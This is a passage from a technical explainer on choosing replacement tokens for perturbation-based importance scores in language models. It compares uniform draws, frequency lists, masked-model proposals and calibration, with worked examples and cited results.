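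The idea is older than language models of this kind. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input, and only one, a 2010 method called IME, averages over uniformly drawn values. They argue that uniform weights are the wrong choice on grounds of probability theory. If a classifier gives the probability of a label $y$ for a complete text, the rules of probability fix what it should be when token $i$ is unknown:

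$$P(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x_{-i})\, P(y \mid x_{i \to v})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$. The weights are the probabilities of each token given the rest of the sentence, which are almost never uniform. The argument is sound if the goal is to estimate what the model would predict without seeing the token. It is weaker against the sensitivity score, which averages distances and so doesn't estimate that prediction. A uniform score still correctly measures how far an arbitrary token moves the output, though that doesn't show the quantity is worth measuring.

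### Lost information and strangeness

If a uniform draw replaces "great" with "carburettor", the sentence loses the information in "great" and gains a word that makes no sense there. Both changes can affect the model's output, and the importance score measures only their combined effect.

The strangeness of the replacement token probably adds more to the score at some positions than at others. It could therefore change the order of the scores as well as raise them, which matters even to a tester who only wants a ranking. For example, a fragment of a rare surname is less odd in a list of actors than in place of a full stop. In a next-token model, a strange token just before the prediction may also have more effect than one at the start of a long prompt.

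*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) gives some idea of how much a strange replacement token can affect a model. In the experiment, 19 open-weight models answered 100 factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an odd word such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. "The" carries little information, so most of the reaction should come from the odd word. In every model, the next eight tokens had higher surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave them. The average rise ranged from 0.06 to 0.54 across models. A panel of three language models judged that between 62% and 97% of the replies had become incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word.

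The program kept replacing "the" throughout the answer, so a sensitivity test would normally have a smaller effect. But the replacements were all ordinary English words or the phrase "Mandela effect", which are less strange than most uniform draws. The comparison was also with the average over a whole normal answer, not with the same eight positions, so the figures are approximate. The differences between models are more useful to a tester, because they suggest that two models could depend equally on a word and still get very different uniform scores.

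### How attention responds to unlikely tokens

An odd token does not always change a model's output much, and the model may instead give it less weight. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which update their representation of each token layer by layer. Each new representation combines information from the tokens in the text, including the token itself, and the attention weights set how much comes from each.

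Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri (2023), in *Attention-Likelihood Relationship in Transformers*, tested five BERT-type models on 20,285 English sentences. In each sentence they replaced one meaningful word with a token to which the model assigned a much lower probability, then measured how much that position attended to itself. In the last layer, this self-attention fell from 0.124 to 0.043 in RoBERTa-base and from 0.134 to 0.046 in RoBERTa-large. The representation at that position therefore drew less on the replacement token and more on the surrounding tokens.

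The pattern does not hold in every layer. In BERT's eighth layer, for example, self-attention rose from 0.038 to 0.060. Ruscio and colleagues also conclude that the attention taken from the odd token spreads evenly over the rest of the sentence, but their evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a test that found no significant difference between two distributions. They suggest that the models handle out-of-place words by cancelling their information. This is plausible for the upper layers, but the experiment did not measure whether the final output changed less, or how much the other words attended to the odd token. All five models read the sentence in both directions, so a next-token model might behave differently.

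Suppose two classifiers both give "The film was great fun." a 0.95 probability of being positive, and replacing "great" with ordinary adjectives changes that probability by 0.30 on average in both. A uniform draw then replaces "great" with "carburettor". The first classifier ignores the odd word and relies on "fun", so its probability falls only to 0.90. The second reacts strongly to the odd word, and its probability falls to 0.50. If most uniform draws had similar effects, "great" would score about 0.05 in the first classifier and 0.45 in the second. The first score is too low and the second too high as a measure of how the classifiers respond to meaningful alternatives, which is 0.30 for both. A tester who wants to know what happens when the position is effectively blank might accept the 0.05.

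Real classifiers can differ this much in their response to altered text, at least when the alteration is masking. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier that detected toxic comments with similar accuracy. They masked each comment's most important tokens one by one until the predicted label changed. The label never changed for 9% of comments with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. Some resistance to masking is reasonable, since about 91% of the comments were harmless and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. But that doesn't explain why two similarly accurate models differ so widely on the same data.

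### Restricting the draw to whole words

The easiest fix is to remove word fragments, code, symbols and tokens from other scripts from the vocabulary, leaving whole words in the language of the text. The draw is still uniform, but over a smaller set, and it keeps most of its practical advantages.

*How Perturbations Propagate* tested something close to this on random replacement. The researchers altered 300 passages from Wikipedia in several ways, including uniform draws from the whole vocabulary and uniform draws of alphabetic tokens in place of whole words. These are GPT-2's results with a 30% replacement rate:

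| Replacement | Average negative log-probability per token | Change in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 0 |
| Any token | 8.57 | 0.577 |
| Alphabetic token in place of a word | 7.38 | 0.569 |

Restricting the draw to alphabetic tokens lowered the text's average surprisal but hardly affected how much the output changed. At a 5% replacement rate, the output changed slightly more with alphabetic tokens (0.205) than with the unrestricted draw (0.179). The drop in surprisal may be partly an artefact, because the average appears to include the inserted tokens, and code fragments are improbable in any context.

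This is discouraging, but it is not a full test of the repair. Alphabetic tokens still include many word fragments, and a replaced word may have contained several tokens. The researchers also did not compute importance scores for single tokens. Drawing whole words seems worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort, but it does not remove the problem. A whole word can still be rare, like "carburettor", and any word is strange in place of a comma. Rarity can also affect a classifier by itself, which is one reason to draw frequent tokens instead.

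### Subtracting the effect of other swaps

A second repair uses the rest of the sentence as a control. The tester makes the same random swaps at every other position and subtracts their average effect:

$$S_i^{\text{adj}} = S_i - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} S_j$$

Suppose the six tokens of "The film was great fun." have uniform scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.13. The five tokens other than "great" average 0.16, so the adjusted score of "great" is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24. The five tokens other than "The" average 0.22, so the adjusted score of "The" is 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12.

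The subtraction cannot change the order of tokens within a sentence. If $T$ is the sum of all $n$ scores, the adjusted score is $(nS_i - T)/(n-1)$, which rises with $S_i$. The subtraction can therefore help only when the tester compares tokens from different sentences or wants to know whether a token stands out from its neighbours. It also removes too much, because the average of the other scores includes the effect of the information those swaps destroyed. In a short sentence where every word matters, an important word could have an adjusted score near zero. Using only positions that carry little information as controls would reduce this problem, but the tester would have to decide in advance which positions those are.

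No published work seems to have tested this subtraction on random token replacement, or on masking in text. *Compared to What?* (2026) comes closest, proposing to compare a targeted edit with a reference set of harmless edits, mainly paraphrases that change a similar amount of text. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) works with images, and estimates how much of a measured effect comes from the alteration itself, partly by ranking features at random.

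Another option is to match the controls more closely. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes a method for estimating which tokens in an AI agent's actions mattered most, and tests it by replacing tokens in a simulated household task. In actions that had helped the agent, replacing high-rated tokens rather than low-rated ones made a difference of 13.7 points in performance. The difference was only 4.8 points when tokens were sorted by how surprising they were, and the ratings still produced a difference of 10.2 points after an adjustment for surprise. This is evidence that surprise does not fully explain the effect of the ratings. But the adjustment uses the surprise of the original tokens, so it does not measure how strange the replacements were.

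### Calibrating the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose correcting the model's outputs instead of choosing better replacements. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by removing or blanking part of the input. In their main example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan moves a classifier towards "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias as the KL divergence between the frequencies of the predicted classes on altered inputs and those on the originals.

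Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of $m$ logits for an altered input, the corrected list is

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. The tester collects many pairs of original and altered inputs, then fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for each altered input matches the model's prediction for the original. The fitting problem is convex, so standard methods can reach the best possible fit without getting stuck in a worse one. Because the bias tends to grow with the share of the input that is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share.

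MCal reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and often did better than retraining the model. The text experiments used Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical questions and replaced words with the fixed string "UNKWORDS", so they tested masking rather than random replacement. A tester could fit the same correction to pairs made with uniform draws, but its success with one repeated string does not show that it would work for thousands of different tokens, each of which might shift the output differently.

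The correction might also shrink some real effects along with the artificial ones, because it is fitted to recover the original prediction for every altered input, including those that have lost a decisive word. It uses only the logits, without information about which word is missing, so it mostly corrects shifts that many altered inputs share. A tester could replace a word known to matter and check that its score is still high after the correction.

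The method suits classifiers better than next-token models. For a question with four possible answers, $W$ and $b$ contain 20 numbers. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, they would contain about 16 billion, twice the number of parameters in the 8B model. Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction can overfit when there are many classes, and suggest penalising large values or keeping only the diagonal of $W$, which would leave about 257,000 numbers for Llama 3. For a next-token model, correcting only the few outcomes that matter to the tester, such as "yes" and "no", would be more practical. Either way, the tester needs access to the logits.

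## Replacing the token with a frequent token from the data

In a collection of film reviews, the frequent-token filter excludes rare words such as "carburettor" and keeps common ones such as "the", "film" and "good". These replacements will appear often in the tested model's training data, but they may not fit the sentence.

### Building the list

The tester chooses a data subset, such as all the reviews in a test set, splits it into tokens with the tested model's tokenizer, counts each token and keeps the most frequent ones. Let $c(v)$ be the count of token $v$ and $F$ the list of tokens that pass the cutoff. The tester can weight the tokens equally or in proportion to their counts:

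$$q(v) = \frac{1}{|F|} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q(v) = \frac{c(v)}{\sum_{u \in F} c(u)}$$

Every token outside $F$ has probability zero. With invented counts for a small set of film reviews, the chances of drawing each token are:

| Token | Count | Top 5, equal weights | Top 10, equal weights | Top 10, proportional weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5,000 | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| comma | 4,200 | 20% | 10% | 21% |
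| full stop | 3,800 | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| "and" | 3,000 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| "of" | 2,000 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "film" | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| "good" | 400 | 0 | 10% | 2% |
| "plot" | 300 | 0 | 10% | 1.5% |
| "funny" | 200 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| "director" | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0.5% |

The top five tokens are all punctuation or function words. The next five are content words, which reflect what the texts are about. Extending the list from five tokens to ten halves the share of function words and punctuation under equal weights, but under proportional weights they still make up 90% of the draws. Equal weights over a few hundred tokens seem a better default, because under proportional weights most runs use the same few function words.

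There is no standard cutoff for which tokens count as frequent. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) counted a word as frequent if it occurred at least 800 times in the training data. That is about one word in 1,100 in the smaller of its two datasets and one in 2,600 in the larger. A rank or a rate is therefore easier to compare across datasets. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* used the most frequent 10% of a vocabulary of about 98,000 tokens, and these made up 91% of the tokens it tested.

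An upper limit on frequency is useful when the tester wants content words, because it excludes words like "the". *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) draws nouns, verbs and adjectives with equal weights from a frequent band of 3.5 to 5.5 on the Zipf scale, or roughly 3 to 300 occurrences per million words. On this scale, 3 means about one occurrence per million words, and each further point means ten times as many. *FreqBLiMP* tests models' knowledge of grammar, but the same kind of band would work for a sensitivity score.

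Boilerplate can distort the counts. If every prompt in the subset begins with "Question:", that word will rank high even if it never occurs in the questions themselves. Counting only the parts of the text that vary avoids this.

### What the model knows about frequent words

Like the uniform filter, this one needs no second model and can use a single list throughout. It also automatically excludes most under-trained tokens, as long as the subset resembles the model's training text.

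The main argument for using a frequent token is that models handle frequent words better. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested language models on pairs of sentences and found that they scored much lower on rare words than on frequent ones. White and Arase found a more mixed pattern in seven open-weight models. They rewrote a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book" using words from different frequency bands. The average log-probability per word of the correct sentences fell by 2.58 from the most frequent words to the rarest, but the models' accuracy at giving the correct sentence the higher probability fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the frequent band and the rarest.

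Rare words therefore made the text much less predictable but did little harm to the models' handling of grammar. The exceptions were mostly cases that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive. On one set of passive sentences, accuracy fell by 15 points when the researchers asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. Frequent replacements probably help a tester by reducing surprise rather than by improving grammar. White and Arase took their frequencies from a general word list, not from the models' training data, so an outside list seems good enough when the training data is secret.

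### Rare words in adversarial attacks

Research on adversarial attacks suggests that rare words can disturb classifiers. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran four attacks that replace words in correctly classified texts. They then counted how often the original words and their replacements had occurred in the classifier's training data. The median counts were:

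| Attack | News articles: original | News articles: replacement | Yelp reviews: original | Yelp reviews: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

Three of the attacks mostly inserted rare words, but BERT-Attack used much more common words and succeeded in 79% of its attempts on news and 93% on reviews. An attack can therefore work without rare words. The inserted words also differed from the originals in other ways. In the news data, 67% of the words that TextFooler removed had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with 25% of the words it inserted. Human judges thought that most of the replacements changed the meaning.

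*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) included a baseline that replaced random words with random synonyms. The replaced words had typically occurred about 2,000 times in the training data and the synonyms about 30 times. A RoBERTa classifier of film reviews was 93.4% accurate on the full test set and 87.3% accurate on a sample of 2,000 reviews altered in this way. Replacing the rare words with frequent words of similar meaning raised accuracy on these reviews to 91.0%.

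These results make it plausible that rarity alone can change a classifier's output, but neither experiment isolates its effect. Random synonyms often have the wrong sense, and the repair can restore the original meaning while substituting a more common word. In one example, an attack changed "smart" and "sweet" to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and the repair changed them back. When Mozes and colleagues limited the attacks to replacements as frequent as the originals, the attacks became much weaker, but the limit also left fewer candidate words. The evidence is still a good reason to prefer frequent tokens, since using them takes no extra effort and removes one possible cause of inflated scores.

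### Frequent tokens in the wrong place

A frequent token can still make the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing "great" with "the" in "The film was great fun." gives "The film was the fun.", and a comma or "of" would be no better. Kim and colleagues weighted every replacement by its frequency in the training data when they measured token importance in a BERT classifier of film reviews. They found the results slightly clearer than with uniform weights but still misleading. They judged this from example sentences, so their finding is better evidence about plausibility than about faithfulness.

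Choosing replacements from the right word class would not make every sentence natural. White and Arase's program chose words with the right grammatical features, and three native English speakers rated the naturalness of the resulting correct sentences from 1 to 5. When the program chose frequent words, sentences from two groups of constructions averaged 3.28 and 2.15, compared with 4.21 and 3.90 in the original benchmark. A filter that ignores grammar would probably produce even less natural sentences.

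Some frequent tokens fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. In Kim and colleagues' example, "It's also, clearly, great fun.", replacing the second comma with "not" lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.457. In a list of 20 equally weighted tokens, "not" would add 0.026 to the comma's score and "a" would add 0.0001, so the comma would look important mainly because "not" is a common word.

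Khandelwal and colleagues found a similar effect in an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. When the word to be predicted had already occurred nearby, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%. Replacing them raised it by up to 14%. One of the replacements they tried had the same part of speech and a similar frequency, so a familiar replacement can evidently harm prediction more than a deletion does.

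The score also depends on the subset. In the earlier film-review example, replacing "great" with "good", "no" and "table" gave distances of 0.02, 0.75 and 0.25. A list from film reviews with only "good" and "no" would give a score of 0.385, while a list from furniture reviews with only "good" and "table" would give 0.135 for the same model and sentence. A tester who compares several groups of texts should therefore use one list for all of them, perhaps limited to tokens that are frequent in every group.

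### Frequent words that signal a label

A frequent word in labelled data may itself be evidence for one label. If "good" replaces an unimportant word in a negative film review, the output may change because the review now contains praise, which can overstate the importance of the original word. If "good" replaces "great" in a positive review, the output may hardly change, which can understate the importance of "great" when the classifier depends heavily on having some word of praise there.

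Even function words can have this effect. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) examined a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words with the strongest statistical link to "neither" were "for" and "to". When the researchers gave a trained classifier single words as input, it assigned each label an average probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. In a dataset with about a hundredth as much training data, the difference was only 2.2 points for the one label they report. The effect could be different inside a full sentence, because single-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge.

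Their statistical test can also screen a frequency list. For two equally common labels, suppose that a word occurs $n$ times and that a share $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences is in texts with the positive label. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}} = 2\sqrt{n}\,(\hat{p} - 0.5)$$

A word that occurs 10,000 times, 53% of them in positive reviews, has a $z$ of 6, while a word that occurs 100 times, 70% of them in positive reviews, has a $z$ of 4. For a list of 100 tokens, a test at the 1% level with a Bonferroni correction requires a $z$ of about 3.7, so it would flag both words as linked to the label. But the second word is much more likely to distort a score when it is drawn. In a large dataset the test may flag most of a frequency list, so the tester should also set a minimum for how far $\hat{p}$ differs from 0.5.

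The sensitivity score ignores the direction of each effect, so balancing positive words against negative ones does not solve the problem. It is better to remove the strongly linked words and report the score with and without them.

### Random text from the same data

Researchers have often tested a long stretch of text by replacing it with a random passage from the same collection. Picking a single token from a random place in the collection is the same as drawing tokens in proportion to their frequency, with no cutoff. A whole passage has roughly the same mix of tokens, but they already follow one another grammatically, so the grammar breaks mainly at the passage's edges.

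Khandelwal and colleagues used this method to separate the effect of words from the effect of their order. Shuffling all the tokens more than 50 positions before the prediction made no difference to their LSTM, but replacing them with a random passage of the same length did. The model was evidently sensitive to which distant words were present but not to their order. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* repeated the experiment in 2021 with a transformer that read up to 8,192 tokens, inserting passages from other books. Overall perplexity hardly changed as long as the nearest 2,000 tokens stayed intact.

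Later models make more use of distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied three models with context windows of at least 100,000 tokens. Doubling the context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens made 40% to 45% of tokens more probable and 35% to 42% less probable. Nouns and adjectives gained the most. The overall improvement was small. In one model, perplexity fell from 2.024 to 2.015. Hu and colleagues lengthened the context instead of replacing it, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

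*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) found that a model usually needs only a short stretch of preceding text to confidently predict the correct next token. An average over all predictions can therefore hide the few that depend on a distant passage. The tester should look at the predictions where that passage ought to matter, such as where a name from it recurs.

Shuffling gives a stricter comparison than random text because it keeps the same tokens. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) used it with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, comparing how well each model predicted a 30-token passage after the original context and after the same context in random order. The difference measures the value of word order separately from the value of having those words in the context, but it does not measure how much any single word matters.

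### Comparing with a matched control

A matched random control can change which groups of tokens appear to matter. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed all the function words more than five tokens before the prediction, perplexity rose by about 15%, but removing the same number of random tokens had a similar effect. Removing the content words raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for removing the same number of random tokens.

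Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, applied the same principle to replacement. They chose a content word for the model to predict, then replaced all the prepositions, articles or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it with newline characters. As a control, they replaced an equal number of random content tokens. These are the results for OPT-1.3B, a next-token model with 1.3 billion parameters, across 21 distances:

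| Tokens replaced | Average fall in the word's probability | Distances where the fall was larger than the control's |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.088 | 16 of 21 |
| Articles | 0.054 | 2 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0.026 | 0 of 21 |

Compared with the control, only the prepositions seem to have a special role, and only at longer distances, whereas all three groups would seem to have one without the control. Replacing the prepositions among the last 5 tokens lowered the probability by 0.064, compared with 0.126 for the control. Over the last 50 tokens, the probability fell by 0.094 for prepositions and 0.063 for the control. Replacing prepositions had a larger effect than the control at 7 of 20 distances in GPT-2, but never did in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

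Even the result for OPT-1.3B is tentative. Repeated runs with the same settings gave average effects that differed by up to a factor of two, which is more than the gap between prepositions and the control at most distances. The 21 distances are also not independent tests, because each longer window contains all the shorter ones. Newlines have their own meaning, often marking the end of a paragraph, and may do more damage when they replace some kinds of token than others.

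The choice of control also determines what the comparison can show. Content tokens usually carry more information than articles, so the result for articles shows only that they mattered no more than content words, not that they had no effect on the prediction. To test whether a particular article matters more than others, the tester should use other articles at similar distances from the prediction as controls and replace them with tokens from the same frequency list.

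## Replacing the token with a masked language model's prediction

A masked language model would seldom replace the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." with "not". Kim and colleagues report that BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.002 there. Under the masked-language-model filter (MLM filter), "not" therefore adds about 0.001 to the comma's score, compared with 0.026 when the replacement is drawn from a list of 20 frequent tokens.

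### From the hidden token to a list of replacements

The masked language model that supplies the replacements is the proposer. For each target token, the tester takes four steps:

1. Replace the target token with the proposer's mask token, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.
2. Run the proposer once and read its probability for every token in that position.
3. Keep the $k$ most probable tokens, or all those above a threshold, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
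4. Run the tested model on every candidate and take a weighted average, or draw a random sample of candidates and take an ordinary average.

The cutoff in step 3 determines most of the cost. Kim and colleagues compared several cutoffs with scores computed from all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary:

| Candidates kept | Average runs of the tested model per token | Correlation with the full calculation |
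|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| Top 100 | 100 | 0.9823 |

A probability threshold of 0.001 gave better results than a fixed list of 100 tokens and needed a third as many runs. This is probably because a threshold keeps only a handful of tokens where the proposer gives them nearly all the probability, and many where hundreds of words would fit. Very short lists are riskier. Pham and colleagues kept only the top ten tokens, which held 81% to 92% of BERT's probability on average, depending on the dataset. The resulting scores correlated with those from a threshold of 0.00001 at only 0.72 on average, although both methods led to the same overall conclusions.

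Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) point out in *TIGTEC* that a longer list also lets in less plausible words. This matters little if each word is weighted by its probability, but a lot if all the words are weighted equally. By default, the text sampler in Alibi, Seldon's open-source explanation library, gives equal weight to the top 100 words.

The proposer and the tested model usually have different vocabularies, so the tester has to convert each prediction to text and retokenize it for the tested model. By default, Seldon's code excludes predictions that are word fragments or punctuation marks. This suits content words but not commas, whose most natural replacements are often other punctuation marks.

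### Input marginalization

Two groups published the weighted-average version in 2020. Harbecke and Alt published first, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. Kim and colleagues followed some months later, calling their method input marginalization. Both groups built on work in image recognition, where researchers had averaged a classifier's output over plausible values of a hidden pixel.

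Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to label $y$, and let $q(v \mid x_{-i})$ be the proposer's probability for token $v$ when token $i$ is hidden. The classifier's expected output without the token is approximately

$$m_i = \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x_{-i})\, f_y(x_{i \to v})$$

This is the average that probability theory requires, with the proposer's estimates in place of the true probabilities. Harbecke and Alt subtract it from the original output:

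$$a_i = f_y(x) - m_i$$

Kim and colleagues compare log-odds instead, using base 2:

$$a_i^{\text{log}} = \log_2 \frac{f_y(x)}{1 - f_y(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1 - m_i}$$

Both versions keep the direction of the effect, which the sensitivity score discards, but opposite effects can cancel out. If the original output is 0.6 and two equally likely replacements give 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so input marginalization gives the token a score of zero, while the sensitivity score is 0.3.

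Harbecke and Alt also propose a measure that would detect this case, the standard deviation of the outputs across replacements, which is 0.3 here. It depends on the surrounding text but not on the original token, so it describes how much the classifier's decision depends on that position.

### Fluent text and its price

The main benefit of the MLM filter is that the altered text is more like the model's training data. In an example from Harbecke and Alt, replacing "masterpiece" in "It's a masterpiece." with "classic" or "failure" keeps the sentence grammatical, whereas deleting the word would not. Any change in output is therefore more likely to come from the change in meaning. Roth and colleagues add that language models seldom predict rare tokens, which removes another possible cause of inflated scores.

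The model that proposes replacements must see the text on both sides of the token. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in training text with highly ranked predictions from a small next-token model, which sees only the preceding text. When these replacements served only as context and not as prediction targets, they harmed the trained model more than uniform draws from the vocabulary did. A better fit with the preceding text helped when the following text also fitted, and otherwise did harm. Because the experiment concerned training, it is only indirect evidence about how a finished model responds to replacements, but it is a good reason not to use a next-token model to propose them.

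A masked language model's suggestions depend on the context, so they must be computed again for each text, but the extra computation may still be modest. For a sentence of 20 tokens with ten candidates each, the masked model runs 20 times and the tested model runs 201 times, including once on the original sentence. Uniform sampling with 25 draws per token doesn't use the masked model, but it runs the tested model 501 times, and the tested model is often far larger.

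A more serious problem is that the importance scores depend on the proposer's predictions. Harbecke and Alt warn that language models sometimes produce text that is ungrammatical, or grammatical but meaningless for the task. The predictions also reflect the proposer's training text. Kim and colleagues first used an ordinary BERT to score the importance of words to a film-review classifier, then trained BERT further on film reviews. The score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. The dependence is harder to detect when the proposer and the tested model are closely related, since they may make the same errors.

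### Why predictable tokens score near zero

The original token is one of the masked language model's candidates, and often the most probable one. Replacing a token with itself changes nothing, so more predictable tokens get lower scores.

Let $p$ be the proposer's probability for the original token, and let $\bar{f}$ be the weighted average output over all the other tokens. The expected output is then

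$$m_i = p\, f_y(x) + (1 - p)\, \bar{f}$$

Subtracting this from the original output gives

$$a_i = f_y(x) - p\, f_y(x) - (1 - p)\, \bar{f} = (1 - p)\,\big(f_y(x) - \bar{f}\big)$$

Both $f_y(x)$ and $\bar{f}$ are probabilities, so they differ by at most 1. Therefore

$$|a_i| \le 1 - p$$

The same factor applies to the sensitivity score, which equals $1 - p$ times the average distance for the other tokens. If the distance never exceeds 1, as with Hellinger distance, the score cannot exceed $1 - p$. KL divergence has no upper bound, but the factor still shrinks the score.

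Pham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a positive film review containing the words "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". With "stepping" hidden, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9793, followed by "rolling" at 0.0050 and "casting" at 0.0021. Even if every other replacement turned a certain positive label into a certain negative one, the expected change for "stepping" would be only 0.0207. If the tester discards all but the top three candidates and rescales their probabilities, "stepping" rises to 0.993 and the maximum expected change falls to 0.007.

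The ceiling depends only on the proposer and the text, so it is the same for a classifier that relies entirely on "stepping" and one that ignores it. In another example, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in "hot air balloons", so the score for "hot" cannot exceed 0.0003 for any classifier.

Such words are common. Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time in three datasets and checked whether BERT's first choice was the original:

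| Dataset | First choice was the original | Same, for words that people had marked as important | Average probability of a correct first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 49% | 41% | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs | 59% | 43% | 0.81 |
| Reading comprehension | 65% | 69% | 0.86 |

The average ceiling was below 0.2 for about half the words or more. Longer texts seem to make the problem worse because they contain more clues to the missing word.

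Pham and colleagues apply this ceiling to input marginalization in general, but the log-odds version has no fixed ceiling. If a classifier's output is 0.999 with "stepping" and zero with any other word, the expected output is 0.978 and the log-odds fall by about 4.5, which is a large score. If the original output is 0.95, they fall by only 0.5. Log-odds can reveal a predictable word's importance when the classifier is almost certain, but they are much less useful otherwise.

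Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the value of the information that a word adds. By that definition, a low score for "stepping" is correct, because a reader could infer the word from "stone". The score is misleading if a tester takes it as evidence that the model does not use the word. A classifier may have learned to respond to "stepping" itself, whether or not the rest of the sentence makes it redundant.

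The flaw also casts doubt on the apparent improvement from training BERT on film reviews. A proposer trained on many reviews presumably gives "film" and "movie" higher probabilities in reviews, which would lower these words' scores even if the classifier relied on them. Kim and colleagues considered the lower scores more reasonable because "film" carries no sentiment, but that is a judgement of how plausible the scores look.

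### Removing the original token

The most direct repair is to exclude the original token and rescale the rest:

$$q'(v) = \frac{q(v \mid x_{-i})}{1 - p} \quad \text{for } v \neq x_i$$

This divides the sensitivity score by $1 - p$, which cancels the factor exactly. The score becomes the average change when the replacement differs from the original token.

For "stepping", the correction multiplies the score by 48. "Rolling" now has a 24% chance of being the replacement and "casting" a 10% chance, although BERT considered both very unlikely. Pham and colleagues object that the remaining candidates are so implausible that the altered text is again out of distribution. The phrase "a good casting stone for director Sprecher" does seem to have this problem, which the MLM filter was meant to solve.

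The objection is much weaker for moderately predictable tokens. In the same sentence, BERT gives "for" a probability of 0.871 and "to" 0.086. After "for" is removed and the other probabilities are rescaled, "to" has a 67% chance, and "a good stepping stone to director Sprecher" is at least close to normal English. Removing the original therefore seems the best default, as long as the tester reports $p$ beside each score. If $p$ is above 0.95, the score depends entirely on candidates that together had less than a 5% chance.

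Discarding every draw that matches the original token gives the same result, but it wastes draws. When the model gives the original token, "stepping", a probability of $p = 0.9793$, there is an 81% chance that ten draws will all be "stepping", leaving nothing to score. Removing the original token and rescaling the other probabilities before drawing avoids this.

Seldon's code does not exclude the original word, but equal weights over 100 candidates give it only a 1% chance of being drawn. Equal weights also strengthen the objection about implausible text, because the hundredth candidate for "stepping" is as likely to be drawn as "rolling".

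### Skipping the top ranks

Removing the original token from the list of predictions still leaves close variants. BERT's second choice for "stone" in the film review is "stones", and substituting it would hardly test whether the classifier uses the word. To avoid such variants, a tester could, for instance, skip the ten most probable tokens and draw from the next forty.

In their training experiment, Yuan and colleagues used highly ranked alternatives as replacements, with an average surprisal of 6.6, compared with 4.0 for the original words and 17.4 for uniform draws. The replacements were less expected than the original words but much closer to them in surprisal than to uniform draws.

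This repair relies on rank, which is a poor measure of how well a word fits. For "stepping", the third candidate already has a probability of only 0.002, so those below the tenth are likely to be very strange. In "The film was ___.", dozens of adjectives fit, so skipping the first ten discards good replacements for no benefit. The tester also still has to exclude the original explicitly, because the proposer may have ranked it below tenth. Removing the original and its variants and using a probability threshold seems better than using a fixed range of ranks.

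### Keeping the original partly visible

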